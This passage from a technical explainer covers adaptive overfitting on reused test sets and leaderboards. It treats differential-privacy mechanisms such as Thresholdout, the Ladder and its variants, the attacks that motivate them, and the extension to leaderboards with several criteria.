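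The majority-vote attack is also less artificial than the n² proofs. It needs no encryption and no knowledge of the data. Feldman and colleagues note that its output resembles that of boosting, a common way to combine many weak models into a strong one. A team could do something similar in good faith by trying many small changes, keeping those that raised the score and averaging the resulting models.

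Adaptive overfitting inflates a good model's score less, but still inflates it. Suppose a model is reliably right on 800 of the 1,000 yes-or-no questions and at chance on the other 200, so its population score is 90%. If the analyst knows which 200 are uncertain and uses the 400 guesses only on those, the reported score rises to about 97%.

People can also use feedback to attack real leaderboards deliberately. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) describes using score feedback to get a perfect score on the first-stage leaderboard of a Kaggle contest on cervical cancer screening, which gave fourth place out of 848. That stage served mainly to show contestants how they were doing.

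## The reusable holdout: limiting what each answer reveals

Adding enough noise to the scores weakens the majority-vote attack. Suppose the evaluation software adds a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points to each score. The analyst then often keeps a guess that should be reversed, and after 400 guesses the final submission scores about 56% on the evaluation set instead of 69%. But the same noise would hide a real improvement of one or two points from an honest developer. The theory of the reusable holdout shows how much noise is enough and how to add it only where it is needed.

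### Differential privacy

The method comes from research on confidential data, such as medical records, where analysts want to learn about a population without exposing any one person. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) first applied it to overfitting. An analyst who learns almost nothing about any single test item can't tailor a model to chance features of the sample.

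Dwork and colleagues use the standard definition. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all data sets S and S′ that differ in one item, and for every set O of possible outputs,

Pr[M(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(S′) ∈ O] + δ.

Replacing one item can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. With ε = 0.05, the factor is about 1.05. If δ is zero, the procedure has pure differential privacy.

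An exact score does not meet this definition. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, and someone swaps one of those 800 for a question it gets wrong. The probability of reporting 80.0% drops from 1 to 0. The usual remedy is to add noise from a Laplace distribution centered at zero, which makes large errors exponentially rare. If the noise has an average size of b, a score on n items has ε = 1/(nb). For 1,000 questions and noise averaging 2 percentage points (b = 0.02), ε is 0.05.

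A short argument connects this to overfitting. Let a procedure with pure differential privacy choose a model using the evaluation set. Pick one question from the set, replace it with a fresh one, and run the procedure again. The definition says that the first model's chance of getting the original question right is at most e^ε times the second model's chance. But the original question played no part in choosing the second model, so for that model it is just another new question. Therefore

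average score on the evaluation set ≤ e^ε × average population score.

If ε = 0.05, chosen models whose population score is 80% can average at most 84.1% on the evaluation set. Jung, Ligett and colleagues (2019), in *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees*, credit this observation to Frank McSherry. The limit applies only to the average, so an individual model's score could still be far from its population score.

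### Why the protection survives a chain of queries

Researchers already knew that a learning algorithm tends to do well on new data if it is stable, meaning that changing one training item barely changes its error. But Dwork and colleagues point out that when an analyst runs several procedures one after another, the combination can be unstable even if each procedure is stable in this older sense.

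When a team sees exact scores, a single question can decide which model it builds. Suppose the team builds model A if the score is at least 80.0% and model B otherwise. Changing one question moves the score by at most 0.1 points, but that can be enough to move it across the threshold. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) therefore requires that changing an item has little effect on the probability distribution of the outputs. Under differential privacy, changing one question barely affects the probability that the reported score reaches 80.0%, so it barely affects the probability that the team builds model A.

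Differential privacy has two properties that make this work for any team:

- **Post-processing.** Whatever someone computes from a private output is equally private, as long as they don't go back to the data. Nobody needs to know how the team decides what to build next. If it sees the evaluation set only through private answers, its next model is itself a private output.
- **Composition.** If k procedures each have pure differential privacy with parameter ε, the whole sequence has parameter kε at most, even if each procedure depends on the earlier outputs.

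For small ε, a finer calculation gives a much better total. In exchange for a small allowance δ′, it is

√(2k·ln(1/δ′)) · ε + kε(e^ε − 1).

With 10,000 queries at ε = 0.001 and a δ′ of one in a million, simple addition gives 10 and this formula gives 0.54. The noise in different answers partly cancels, so the total grows roughly in proportion to √k rather than k.

### The transfer theorem

An answer can be wrong because the mechanism added noise to the evaluation-set average, or because that average differs from the population value. The transfer theorem bounds the total error from both sources. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) proves a version of it. If a mechanism's answers stay within α of the evaluation-set averages, and the mechanism is differentially private with ε = α and a small enough δ, then its answers also stay within a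 constant multiple of α of the population values. This holds with high probability for all k adaptive queries at once.

For pure differential privacy, Dwork and colleagues give a simple bound on a single model chosen through the mechanism:

P(|evaluation-set average − population score| > ε) ≤ 6·exp(−ε²n).

This is close to Hoeffding's inequality for a model fixed in advance, but ε is now both the privacy parameter and the margin. Adding more noise allows a smaller ε but moves each answer further from the evaluation-set average. Without noise, the answers are exact evaluation-set averages, with no guarantee about the population. A mechanism that always answers 50% cannot overfit, but it is useless because its answers don't depend on the data.

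Jung and colleagues prove the theorem by imagining that, after the last answer, someone discards the evaluation set and draws another from all the sets that could have produced the same transcript, according to their probabilities given that transcript. Someone who saw only the transcript could not tell the two sets apart, so the answers must be as accurate for the new set as for the old one. The answers must therefore be close to the average value over all such sets. Differential privacy ensures that the transcript hardly changes the probability that any particular item was in the set, so this average is close to the population value. Adding the two distances gives the bound.

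With a reusable holdout, the required number of items grows more slowly as the number of queries increases. The table follows Bassily and colleagues but leaves out constants and minor logarithmic factors.

| How the analyst gets answers | Items needed for k queries with error α | Effect of 100 times as many queries |
|---|---|---|
| Queries fixed in advance, plain averages | log k / α² | Slightly more items |
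| Adaptive queries, fresh items each time | k / α² | 100 times as many |
| Adaptive queries, plain averages on one set | k / α² | 100 times as many |
| Adaptive queries, noisy averages on one set | √k / α² | 10 times as many |

Without noise, the worst-case guarantee for reusing one set is no better than collecting fresh data for every query. Dwork and colleagues also describe a mechanism that needs far fewer items when k is very large, but its running time is proportional to the number of possible data items, which is usually enormous. Noisy averages take little computation and are still used. For example, *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) applies the transfer result and Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to leaderboards.

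### Thresholdout

Developers often have a reasonable estimate of a model's score before they touch the holdout, namely its score on the training data. They need the holdout mainly to find out when that estimate is wrong. Thresholdout, the mechanism of Dwork and colleagues, uses this to save on feedback. It holds both data sets, a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget B, and developers can do whatever they like with the training set. For each model they submit, it follows these steps:

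1. If the budget is used up, refuse to answer.
2. Compute the model's average score on the training set and on the holdout.
3. Compare the difference between the two scores with T plus some random noise.
4. If the difference is no larger, return the training score and leave the budget alone.
5. If it is larger, return the holdout score plus noise, and subtract one from the budget.

The algorithm adds Laplace noise of scale σ to the released holdout score. The Laplace noise on the threshold has two parts, one of scale 2σ, which the algorithm redraws each time it spends budget, and one of scale 4σ, which it redraws for every query. Without the threshold noise, a single holdout item could decide which side of the threshold a model falls on, and a careful analyst could work out exact holdout scores by submitting models close to the threshold.

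Suppose T is 4 points. If a model scores 86% on the training set and 84% on the holdout, Thresholdout will usually return 86%. The developers could have computed that themselves, so they learn from the holdout only that the two scores roughly agree. A model that has memorised its training data might score 99% on the training set and 80% on the holdout. Thresholdout would then return something near 80% and use one unit of budget.

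The total privacy loss is at most ε = 2B/(σn), which depends on the budget B but not on the number of queries. The required holdout size grows with the logarithm of the number of queries and, up to logarithmic factors, with the square root of B. Thresholdout can therefore answer a number of queries exponential in the holdout size n, as long as fewer than about n² of them reveal overfitting to the training set.

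This saving disappears if nearly every model overfits its training data, because nearly every query then uses up budget. Large neural networks often fit their training data almost perfectly. However, Dwork and colleagues note that the proof works with any initial estimate, so a team could use the score on a separate validation set instead. They also describe a one-sided version that uses budget only when the initial estimate is too high.

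### The experiment on synthetic data

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on a version of Freedman's paradox. They generated 10,000 training items and 10,000 holdout items, each with 10,000 attributes drawn from a standard normal distribution. They assigned each item's label by coin toss, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time on new data.

Their simulated analyst measured each attribute's correlation with the label on the training and holdout sets. It kept attributes whose two correlations had the same sign and were both at least 0.01 in size, which is one standard deviation here. It then predicted the label by a majority vote of the k remaining attributes with the largest training correlations, counting each in the direction of its correlation.

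With k = 500 and an ordinary holdout, the classifier scored over 63% on both the training set and the holdout, averaged over 100 repetitions. On fresh data it stayed at 50%. The filter is enough to explain the 63%. A purely random correlation that passes it averages about 1.5 standard deviations, or 0.015. Adding 500 of these gives the correct label a lead of

500 × 0.01525 / √500 ≈ 0.34

standard deviations, and a normal approximation turns this into 63%. The analyst has in effect carried out the majority-vote attack while following a common recipe for building a classifier. Dwork and colleagues note that neither cross-validation (repeatedly splitting the data) nor the bootstrap would solve the problem, because both would still use the same data to select the attributes and to test the classifier.

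The analyst then repeated the procedure using Thresholdout, with a threshold of 0.04 and a noise setting of 0.01. An attribute's training and holdout correlations typically differ by only about 0.014, so most answers came from the training set and revealed little about the holdout. The classifier still overfit the training set, but its accuracy on the holdout stayed close to its accuracy on fresh data. The accuracy Thresholdout reported was also valid, although it could be off by up to 4 percentage points when the training and holdout values were within the threshold of each other.

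In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes had a real but weak connection to the label. Their averages were 0.06 higher for one label and 0.06 lower for the other, so a vote of just those 20 would be right about 61% of the time on new data. The analyst still found a good classifier through Thresholdout, so the noise did not hide this pattern.

These results support the idea of a reusable holdout more than they support its formal guarantee. The threshold and noise were smaller than the proof requires, and the experiment used Gaussian noise instead of the Laplace noise in the published algorithm. The simulated analyst also followed one fixed procedure and did not try to get around the mechanism.

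### Short answers and max-information

Limiting the length of the answers also prevents overfitting, without adding noise. If all the feedback so far fits in b bits, there are at most 2^b possible transcripts, so a given analyst has at most 2^b possible next models, and the union bound only has to cover those. Dwork and colleagues use this description-length argument for a second mechanism, SparseValidate, which answers only yes or no and stops after a set number of yeses.

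Suppose "yes" means that a model has failed a check. A thousand yes-or-no answers can form 2^1000 different transcripts, far too many for a useful bound. If at most two of the answers can be yes, only 500,501 transcripts are possible. With 1,000 test questions, the union bound then gives the next model a 95% margin of 9.2 points, even after a thousand adaptive queries. This holds for any yes-or-no function of the holdout, including one that depends heavily on a single item, so limiting the number of reported failures is useful even without differential privacy.

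Neither approach contains the other. A one-bit answer can reveal a fact about one particular item, which differential privacy rules out, while a private answer can be as long as one likes. Dwork and colleagues unify them through max-information, which measures how much an output can change the probability of any data set. For a random data set S and an output Y, it is the smallest k such that, for every possible s and y,

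P(S = s | Y = y) ≤ 2^k · P(S = s).

For any kind of misleading result, such as a score more than 10 points too high, this gives

P(misleading result after selection) ≤ 2^k · (highest probability for any model fixed in advance).

Each bit of max-information at most doubles the risk that a model's score is misleadingly high. With 1,000 questions, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that a fixed model's score is at least 10 points too high to about two in a billion. For a model chosen using test results that reveal 20 bits of max-information, the limit rises to about 0.2%.

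A slightly relaxed version of max-information ignores events with a total probability of at most β. With β = 0.01, an exact score on 1,000 questions has a max-information of at most 17 bits, since it has 1,001 possible values. A noisy score with ε = 0.05 has at most 5.5 bits. Bits from successive answers add up, even if each query depends on earlier answers, so a team can mix short exact answers with noisy ones and keep a single total. The bound for noisy answers covers only pure differential privacy, so it doesn't apply to Gaussian noise.

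### How far the guarantees reach in practice

Jung and colleagues write that this research has had little effect on practice, largely because the guarantees improve on using fresh data only for enormous data sets. By Hoeffding's inequality, answering 1,000 adaptive queries with fresh items each time would take about 530,000 items, if every answer must be within 10 points of the population value at 95% confidence. The original theorem for Thresholdout, with a budget of only ten, requires about 17 million. Jung and colleagues' sharper analysis of plain Gaussian noise lowers the requirement to about 270,000, fewer than fresh data would take. But by the same formula, fresh data still takes fewer items below roughly 300 queries, the point at which both methods need about 150,000.

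Most evaluation sets are far smaller. A team with 1,000 questions could split them into three parts and get three answers with this 10-point guarantee. A proof for noisy answers does not give the team a better guarantee.

Tighter proofs may not improve the error bound for Gaussian noise by much. Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, attacked this method on a dataset of 5,000 items and produced errors within a factor of 2.5 of their improved bound, even with 50,000 queries. For Thresholdout, the gap between the proven bound and the worst error they could produce was much larger, either because the proof is very pessimistic or because nobody has found the best attack.

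Rogers and colleagues respond with Guess and Check, a method that does not rely on a worst-case bound for the mechanism producing the answers. It splits the data in two. Any method, including Thresholdout, can use one part to guess an answer and its margin of error. The other part is a holdout for checking the guess. If the guess passes, the analyst receives it unchanged. If it fails, the analyst receives a rounded holdout value, and later checks become stricter to account for the extra information. The guarantee comes from counting possible transcripts, as with SparseValidate.

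In tests, checking guessed answers against a reusable holdout worked better than using fresh data once there were about 2,000 items. When the guesses were produced by adding Gaussian noise, the method supported roughly a hundred times as many queries as the best direct bound. In one run with 30,000 items, only four of 40,000 guesses failed. But most of the queries in that run were random and fixed in advance. Difficult adaptive queries came only at perfect squares (the 1st, 4th, 9th and so on), so there were only about 200 of them. A development team that adapts at every step could use up the holdout much faster.

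The noise makes small improvements hard to detect. The team that kept a change because its score rose from 80.0% to 80.9% would learn little from scores with noise averaging 2 points. Repeating the query would average out the noise, but each repetition adds to the privacy loss. *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Blanc, 2023) shows that if each query uses only a random subsample of the data and returns only a few bits, the randomness of the subsample is enough to protect against overfitting without added noise. The answers are still imprecise because each comes from fewer items.

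All of these guarantees also require every use of the holdout to go through the mechanism. Developers may share its answers freely and base any decision on them, but they must not read the items or get exact scores any other way. A max-information analysis can account for an occasional exact score if someone records it, but if developers routinely see exact scores, the holdout protects no better than an ordinary one. A public benchmark cannot meet this condition, since anyone can download the questions and score a model privately. Google Research suggests using these methods for a company's internal benchmark, which can meet the condition if the company keeps the items on a server that returns only the mechanism's answers. Once the budget runs out, the company has to collect a new holdout.

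## The Ladder: a leaderboard that reports only clear improvements

The reusable holdout is meant to give an accurate answer about every model a team submits, which takes a lot of data. A contest leaderboard needs an accurate score only for the best model so far. Blum and Hardt showed that a leaderboard with this narrower goal can stay accurate through a very large number of adaptive submissions. Their method, the Ladder, releases a new score only when a submission clearly beats the previous best.

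### Leaderboard error

Let f_1, …, f_k be the submitted models, V(f) the population score of a model, and R_t the number on display after submission t. Blum and Hardt define

leaderboard error = max over t ≤ k of | R_t − max over i ≤ t of V(f_i) |.

The error is the largest difference, over the whole contest, between the number displayed after each submission and the population score of the best model so far. A poor submission doesn't have to change the display, so the error can be zero even if the submission's developers never learn how poor it was. The limit of about n² queries doesn't apply here, because it concerns mechanisms that must answer every query accurately.

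Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, points out that tuning a model's settings and deciding when to stop training also require only a good estimate of how well the best model so far performs.

### The algorithm on six submissions

The organisers first choose a step size η. The Ladder then does the following for each submission:

1. Compute its score on the holdout.
2. If the score beats the displayed number by more than η, display the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
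3. Otherwise, display the old number again.

The first submission always gets a score. In the invented series below, the step is 2 points and entrants see only the displayed score.

| Submission | Holdout score (%) | Displayed score (%) | Best population score so far (%) | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.3 | 72 | 71.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 72.9 | 72 | 71.9 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 69.5 | 72 | 71.9 | 0.1 |
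| 4 | 74.6 | 74 | 73.8 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 75.8 | 74 | 75.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 77.1 | 78 | 76.2 | 1.8 |

The second submission is better than the first and the third is worse, but both get the same response because neither scores above 74%. The fifth needs more than 76% and falls just short. The sixth scores above 76%, and rounding raises its score to 78%. The leaderboard error for the series is 1.8 points.

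Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, noticed that rounding scores already creates a step between them. Zheng's simpler version of the Ladder shows the best rounded score so far, which would be 76% after the fifth submission.

### Why the number of submissions hardly matters

Blum and Hardt prove that, for any team and any ε > 0,

P(error after submission t > ε + η) ≤ exp( −2ε²n + (1/η + 2)·ln(4t/η) + 1 ).

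With a well-chosen step, the leaderboard error is therefore at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) with high probability. The proof counts transcripts:

1. The displayed score never falls, and every rise is at least η. With a step of 2 points, it can rise from 0% to 100% in at most 50 rises.
2. To write down the whole transcript, one only has to list which submissions changed the display and what it then showed. Every other entry repeats the one before.
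3. As with SparseValidate, the number of possible transcripts limits the number of models the team could have built, so a union bound can cover them all. With high probability, every one of them has a holdout score within ε of its population score.
4. The displayed number is never more than η away from the best holdout score so far, so the total error is at most ε + η.

Suppose the holdout has 100,000 items and the team makes 1,000 submissions. With a step of 2 points, an exact count gives about 2 × 10^87 possible models. The union bound depends only on the logarithm of this number, so the margin is 3.2 points at 95% confidence. Adding the step gives a total of 5.2 points. A million submissions would raise the total only to 7.3. If the leaderboard displayed exact scores instead, 1,000 submissions could produce about 10^5000 transcripts, and the same argument would give a margin of 24 points.

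The cube root comes from the choice of step size, η. Describing each rise takes about ln k nats, and there can be up to 1/η rises, so the margin is roughly √(ln k / (ηn)). A smaller step lets the leaderboard show finer differences but allows more transcripts, which widens the margin. *The Ladder Mechanism for ML Competitions* derives the best step by setting the margin equal to η, which makes η³ proportional to ln k / n, apart from smaller logarithmic terms.

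Blum and Hardt also prove that no leaderboard can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k / n), even for models fixed in advance. The Ladder's bound exceeds this limit by a larger factor on larger holdouts, because a hundred times as many items would divide the bound by about 4.6 and the limit by 10.

The guarantee is weak for small test sets. With 1,000 questions and 1,000 submissions, the same count gives a bound of about 27 points on the total error, even with the best step size.

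The Ladder also relies on each team having only one account. If a team opens a new account for each submission, every submission is a first submission and gets a score, so the Ladder becomes an ordinary leaderboard. Zheng proves that with M accounts the error bound grows with the cube root of M, so eight accounts double the bound. To avoid depending on honest registration, Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each rank instead of each team, and comparing every new submission with the ranks in order from the top.

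### A step that adjusts itself

Organisers may not know a good step size before the contest starts, so Blum and Hardt offer a parameter-free version. It takes the difference between the new submission's result and the best one so far on each of the n items, computes the standard deviation s of these differences, and releases a new score if the gain exceeds s/√n. This is a paired t-test with a lenient threshold of one standard error. The threshold is lower for similar models because chance affects their results in much the same way. If two models disagree on 100 of 1,000 items, the new one must gain about 1 point; if they disagree on 400, it must gain about 2.

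Blum and Hardt call this use of the t-test mainly heuristic. The test does not account for later submissions depending on the holdout, and Blum and Hardt do not correct for running it many times.

Zheng found that an attacker can exploit the adjustable step by submitting answers that differ from the current best on only two questions. If both changes are right, the score on 1,000 questions rises by 0.2 points. The required gain is only about 0.14, so the leaderboard reports the improvement, and the attacker can discover the hidden answers two at a time. With a fixed step of 2 points, the leaderboard would not report such small gains.

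### An attack and a real contest

Blum and Hardt tested the parameter-free version against the majority-vote attack, using the simulated contest with 4,000 public labels described earlier. They adapted the attack to the Ladder by keeping only guesses that raised the displayed score. The resulting overfitting was no larger than the expected luck of the best random guess. With 1,000 guesses, that luck would be about 2.6 points, whereas the majority vote can gain more than 15 points from exact scores. The attack fails because each new record is harder for a random guess to beat. Only about log k of the k guesses set a record, so the final vote combines few guesses.

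Blum and Hardt then replayed a real Kaggle contest, Photo Quality Prediction, in which 200 teams had made 1,830 submissions. The contest used 3,600 test items for the public leaderboard and 8,400 for the private one, which decided the final ranking. They ran 1,785 of the submissions through the parameter-free Ladder and compared the results with Kaggle's. In the private top ten, only the sixth and eighth places swapped. In the public top ten, the fifth, sixth and seventh places changed order.

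To see whether such changes mattered, they compared the top public submission with each of the next nine on the private data. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the eighth- and ninth-place submissions differed significantly from the leader. The contest data were therefore too noisy to determine most of the order at the top.

The replay shows that the Ladder would have done little harm to the rankings. It could not show much benefit, because the original contest had little overfitting. The leading submissions did slightly worse on the public items than on the private ones. The entrants also saw Kaggle's ordinary scores as they worked, and they might have built different models with the Ladder's sparser feedback.

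### The shaky Ladder

Hardt's 2017 version adds random noise to the comparison with the previous best and to each released score. This lowers the error bound from the order of n^(−1/3) to n^(−2/5), again ignoring logarithms. Increasing the number of items a hundredfold then cuts the bound by a factor of 6.3 instead of 4.6.

The improvement comes from differential privacy, used much as in Thresholdout, where only some answers use up the budget. Here ε is the privacy parameter for one release. The noise is about 1/(εn), and the step must be at least about that large, or noise alone would set new records. The score can then rise at most about εn times. Under the composition rule, the total privacy loss is about ε·√(εn), which the transfer theorem turns into a bound on overfitting. The bound equals the step when ε is about n^(−3/5), and both are then about n^(−2/5).

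Hardt also proves that a leaderboard needs this kind of noise to do better than n^(−1/3). The proof covers any method whose released scores stay very close to the exact holdout scores, including both of the original Ladders. It uses an attack in which every submission sets a new record and so receives a score. Suppose the analyst already knows the answers to some easy questions. The analyst guesses at random on the hard questions, gets many of the easy ones wrong on purpose at first, and corrects a few more of them in each submission. The analyst can then subtract the known gain from each score to see how well the guesses did.

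In Hardt's simulations, adding noise three times as large as the chance variation in a random guess's score mostly neutralised the majority-vote attack. The theorem calls for more noise than that, but even this amount is about 4.7 percentage points on a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The simulations added noise to the ordinary majority-vote attack and did not run a full contest with the shaky Ladder.

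Hardt conjectured that an error of order n^(−1/2) is possible, but any improvement on n^(−2/5) would also improve the best known bounds for general adaptive queries, which researchers had long failed to do. For a single ranking, the bound in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* still has the n^(−2/5) rate.

### What participants give up

The Ladder hides some real progress. In the invented series, the sixth submission scored 77.1% but the display rounded it up to 78%, so the next one must score above 80%. A model at 79.9% would leave the display unchanged despite a gain of 2.8 points. Several small gains may together exceed the step, because the Ladder compares each submission with the displayed score. But until then the team has to keep building on changes it cannot confirm, and when the score rises, it will not know which changes helped.

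Entrants learn even less from a failed submission. A file with its rows in the wrong order gets the same response as a model that missed the threshold by a tenth of a point. Entrants can catch large errors by setting aside some of their training data, but this leaves them less to train on.

Entrants must also accept ties. With a step of 1 point, models scoring 63.6% and 64.4% both appear at 64%. Showing their exact order would be unsafe, even if the scores were hidden. Zheng describes an attacker with two accounts who changes one answer at a time and submits from whichever account is behind. Each correct change moves that account ahead, so the attacker can eventually work out every answer from the ranks alone.

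Showing smaller differences in score takes far more data. Zheng estimates that keeping the error to 1 point takes about a million test items, and organisers with that many might do better to give them to entrants for training. Kaggle already limits how often teams can submit and uses separate data to choose the winner, and these measures need fewer items.

### Do researchers already behave like the Ladder?

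Blum and Hardt end by explaining why reusing a holdout sometimes does little harm. If researchers use it only to check whether their latest model scores well above the previous best, they are in effect running the Ladder themselves, even if the leaderboard displays every score. The reasoning is sound because the proof depends only on how many models the feedback could have led researchers to build. The bound applies if they would have built the same models after seeing only the Ladder's output.

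That takes a lot of discipline. Researchers would have to ignore how badly a failed model did, although a 3-point drop is a useful hint to try the opposite change. They could not look at which questions the model got wrong, which would reveal much more than the score. They would also have to disregard small gains. The team that kept a change because its score rose from 80.0% to 80.9% was using a step of less than a point, and with a step that small, the counting argument gives no useful guarantee on 1,000 questions.

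Publication habits may help limit adaptive overfitting, because if researchers publish only new records, other groups learn little from the failed attempts. But each group still sees its own failures, and the published records are often not clear improvements. In 2025, for example, the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose many times by small amounts.

Even with perfect discipline, the general bound of about 27 points would not explain why a score on 1,000 questions was accurate to within a point or two. The argument is stronger for short projects with few improvements. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) uses a version of the Ladder that tells AI agents only whether a model improved on the best so far, and stops after 50 queries or seven improvements. At most about 14 million transcripts can lead to the seventh improvement, which gives a margin of 4.7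 points on 5,000 items.

The argument also assumes that everyone is trying to lead the same ranking. With several rankings, many more submissions can take the lead in one of them, and each one that does gives its developers new feedback.

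## Leaderboards with several criteria

Many leaderboards for language models report several scores for each model, and different models lead on different scores. *HELM Capabilities* (Xu, Mai and Liang, 2025) tested 22 models on five sets of tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest average, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet led on general knowledge and graduate-level reasoning, Palmyra-X-004 on following instructions, and DeepSeek v3 on dialogue.

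If 1,000 equally good models arrive in random order on a leaderboard with one ranking, only about seven set a record. If each model instead gets five scores, with independent luck in each, about 270 of the 1,000 are not beaten on all five by any earlier model. With ten scores, the number is about 845. A leaderboard that reports every such model gives developers hundreds of pieces of feedback instead of about seven.

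Allouah and Duchi, in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, work out how many test items such a leaderboard needs to stay accurate.

### Weighted leaderboards

Let a benchmark have d criteria. A model's profile is its list of d population scores, V(f). A user chooses a weighting w, which is a list of d weights that are not negative and add up to 1, and compares models by their weighted average w · V(f). After t submissions, the best weighted score is

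V_t(w) = max over i ≤ t of w · V(f_i).

In each round a developer submits a model, a user requests a weighting w_t, and the leaderboard returns one number, v_t. The leaderboard is (ε, β)-valid for k submissions if

P( |v_t − V_t(w_t)| ≤ ε for every t ≤ k ) ≥ 1 − β,

whatever the source of the data and however developers and users react to earlier answers. With one criterion, this is the condition that the single-score Ladder meets.

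Few leaderboards let users set the weight of each criterion. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that does, using votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. In that data, the model minimax-m1 ranks 19th overall and first in mathematics.

Publishing a score for each category has the same effect as letting people request any weighted average, because they can compute the averages from the category scores. If those scores are accurate enough to give every weighted average, producing them takes at least as many test items as answering the requests one by one. Per-category results therefore count as richer feedback, even if the leaderboard also shows an overall average. The same applies to suites of safety tests, such as *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), which combines five benchmarks.

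Adaptive overfitting also applies to a Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on every criterion. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (Shan, Ai and Ren, 2026) proposes reporting this frontier for Chatbot Arena instead of a single ranking. Its method limits the number of human votes needed to find the frontier among a fixed list of models, but does not address models that developers build in response to earlier results.

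### Frontier capacity

Take two criteria and three models, submitted in this order:

| Model | First criterion (%) | Second criterion (%) | Equal weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 50 |
| 2 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 3 | 10 | 90 | 50 |

With equal weights, the second model beats the first by 10 points, and the third does not beat the second. But if a user cares only about the second criterion, the third model beats both earlier ones by at least 30 points. So each new model beats all its predecessors by at least 10 points under some weighting.

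Allouah and Duchi define the frontier capacity M(γ) as the length of the longest sequence in which each new profile beats every earlier one by at least γ under some allowed weighting. The margin γ is needed because a leaderboard with some error cannot reliably show a tiny improvement.

With a single criterion and a margin of 2 points, the capacity is only about 50, which matches the limit on how many times the Ladder's displayed score can rise. If users can choose any weighting, the capacity can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. For a simulation with 36 criteria, Allouah and Duchi constructed 4,096 profiles, each beating all the others by about 2 points under its own weighting.

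The construction places the profiles on a surface that bulges outward. Every point on such a surface is the furthest out in its own direction, and that direction gives the weighting under which the profile wins. Each new criterion adds directions, so the number of well-separated points multiplies.

### From log k to √k

Let n* be the smallest number of test items with which every benchmark with d criteria can have a valid leaderboard for k adaptive submissions, under all weightings. For a fixed, sufficiently small error and failure probability, Allouah and Duchi prove that

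- n* = Θ_d(log k) for every fixed d,
- n* = Θ(√k) when d ≥ C·log k.

C is a constant, and Θ means "grows in proportion to, up to constant factors". The subscript d means those factors depend on d, the number of criteria. They can grow exponentially with d, which is how the first rate turns into the second.

For a fixed number of criteria, going from 1,000 submissions to 100,000 eventually requires about two-thirds more test items. At the second rate, the same increase requires ten times as many, as it does for a mechanism that must answer every adaptive query accurately. The Ladder's advantage over such a mechanism disappears once there are enough criteria.

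Not many criteria are needed, because log k grows slowly. The capacity is exponential in d, so it reaches k when d is proportional to log k. Going from 1,000 submissions to a million only doubles log k. However, the theorem doesn't specify C, so the organisers of a benchmark with five or ten criteria can't use it to determine which rate applies to them.

### Why the leaderboard has to answer every query

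Allouah and Duchi prove the lower bound by a reduction. They show that an analyst can use any valid weighted leaderboard to answer arbitrary adaptive queries, so the leaderboard needs at least as many items as answering those queries requires.

Suppose the analyst wants the population average μ_t of some query whose values lie between −1 and 1. Before the interaction starts, the analyst fixes a sequence of profiles b_1, b_2, … in which each beats all earlier ones by γ under a known weighting w_t. In round t, the analyst submits a model with the profile

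(1 − 2ρ) · b_t + ρ · (1 + μ_t) · (1, …, 1), where ρ = γ/4,

and requests the weighting w_t. The unknown average shifts all d scores by the same amount. Because the weights add up to 1, the weighted score shifts by that amount too.

With a margin of 10 points, the shift is between 0 and 5 points. The factor 1 − 2ρ shrinks the margin to 9.5 points, so the new model still leads by at least 4.5 points whatever the value of μ_t. The leaderboard must therefore report the new model's own score. The analyst subtracts the known part from this score, divides by ρ, and gets μ_t with an error of at most 4ε/γ. The analyst can then use this answer to choose the next query.

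This works for as many rounds as there are separated profiles, up to k. The known limits on adaptive queries then imply that the leaderboard needs at least on the order of √min(k, M) items. The weightings can all be public and fixed beforehand, and ordinary yes-or-no classifiers can produce the required profiles.

Hiding the scores doesn't remove this problem. Allouah and Duchi prove a similar bound for a leaderboard that only names a model close to the best. The analyst submits two models based on the same profile, one shifted by the unknown average and the other by a chosen amount, and sees which one the leaderboard names. The analyst then repeats this with new profiles, using binary search to locate the average.

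### The Frontier Ladder

For the upper bound, Allouah and Duchi extend the Ladder to several criteria. The obvious extension, which compares each submission with the previous best under the weighting the user has just requested, can lose good models. Suppose the leaderboard holds a model that scores 100% on the first criterion and 0% on the second, and a model with the opposite scores arrives while a user is asking about the first criterion. This extension would discard the new model, even though the next user may care only about the second criterion.

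The Frontier Ladder therefore checks all weightings. It keeps a list of retained profiles and does the following for each submission:

1. Compute the model's average on each criterion over the hidden test items.
2. Find the weighting under which the model has its largest lead over the retained profiles.
3. Compare that lead with a threshold, adding noise to the comparison as Thresholdout does.
4. If the lead is large enough, add Gaussian noise to the new profile and retain it.
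5. Answer the user's request with the best weighted score among the retained profiles.

The retained profiles form a separated sequence, so their number cannot exceed the frontier capacity at a margin of one-fortieth of the target error. The required number of test items grows with the square root of that number, roughly as √M, as with Thresholdout's budget. The organisers can publish the full list of retained profiles using about the same number of test items.

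When M is larger than k, this does not reduce the number of items needed. A better method is then to ignore the profiles and add noise to the best weighted score in every round, which takes on the order of √k items. For a target error of 10 points, the proven upper limit on M is about 160,000 with two criteria, compared with 401 with one. The true capacity may be lower, but nobody has shown that the Frontier Ladder would help a two-criterion leaderboard with a few thousand submissions.

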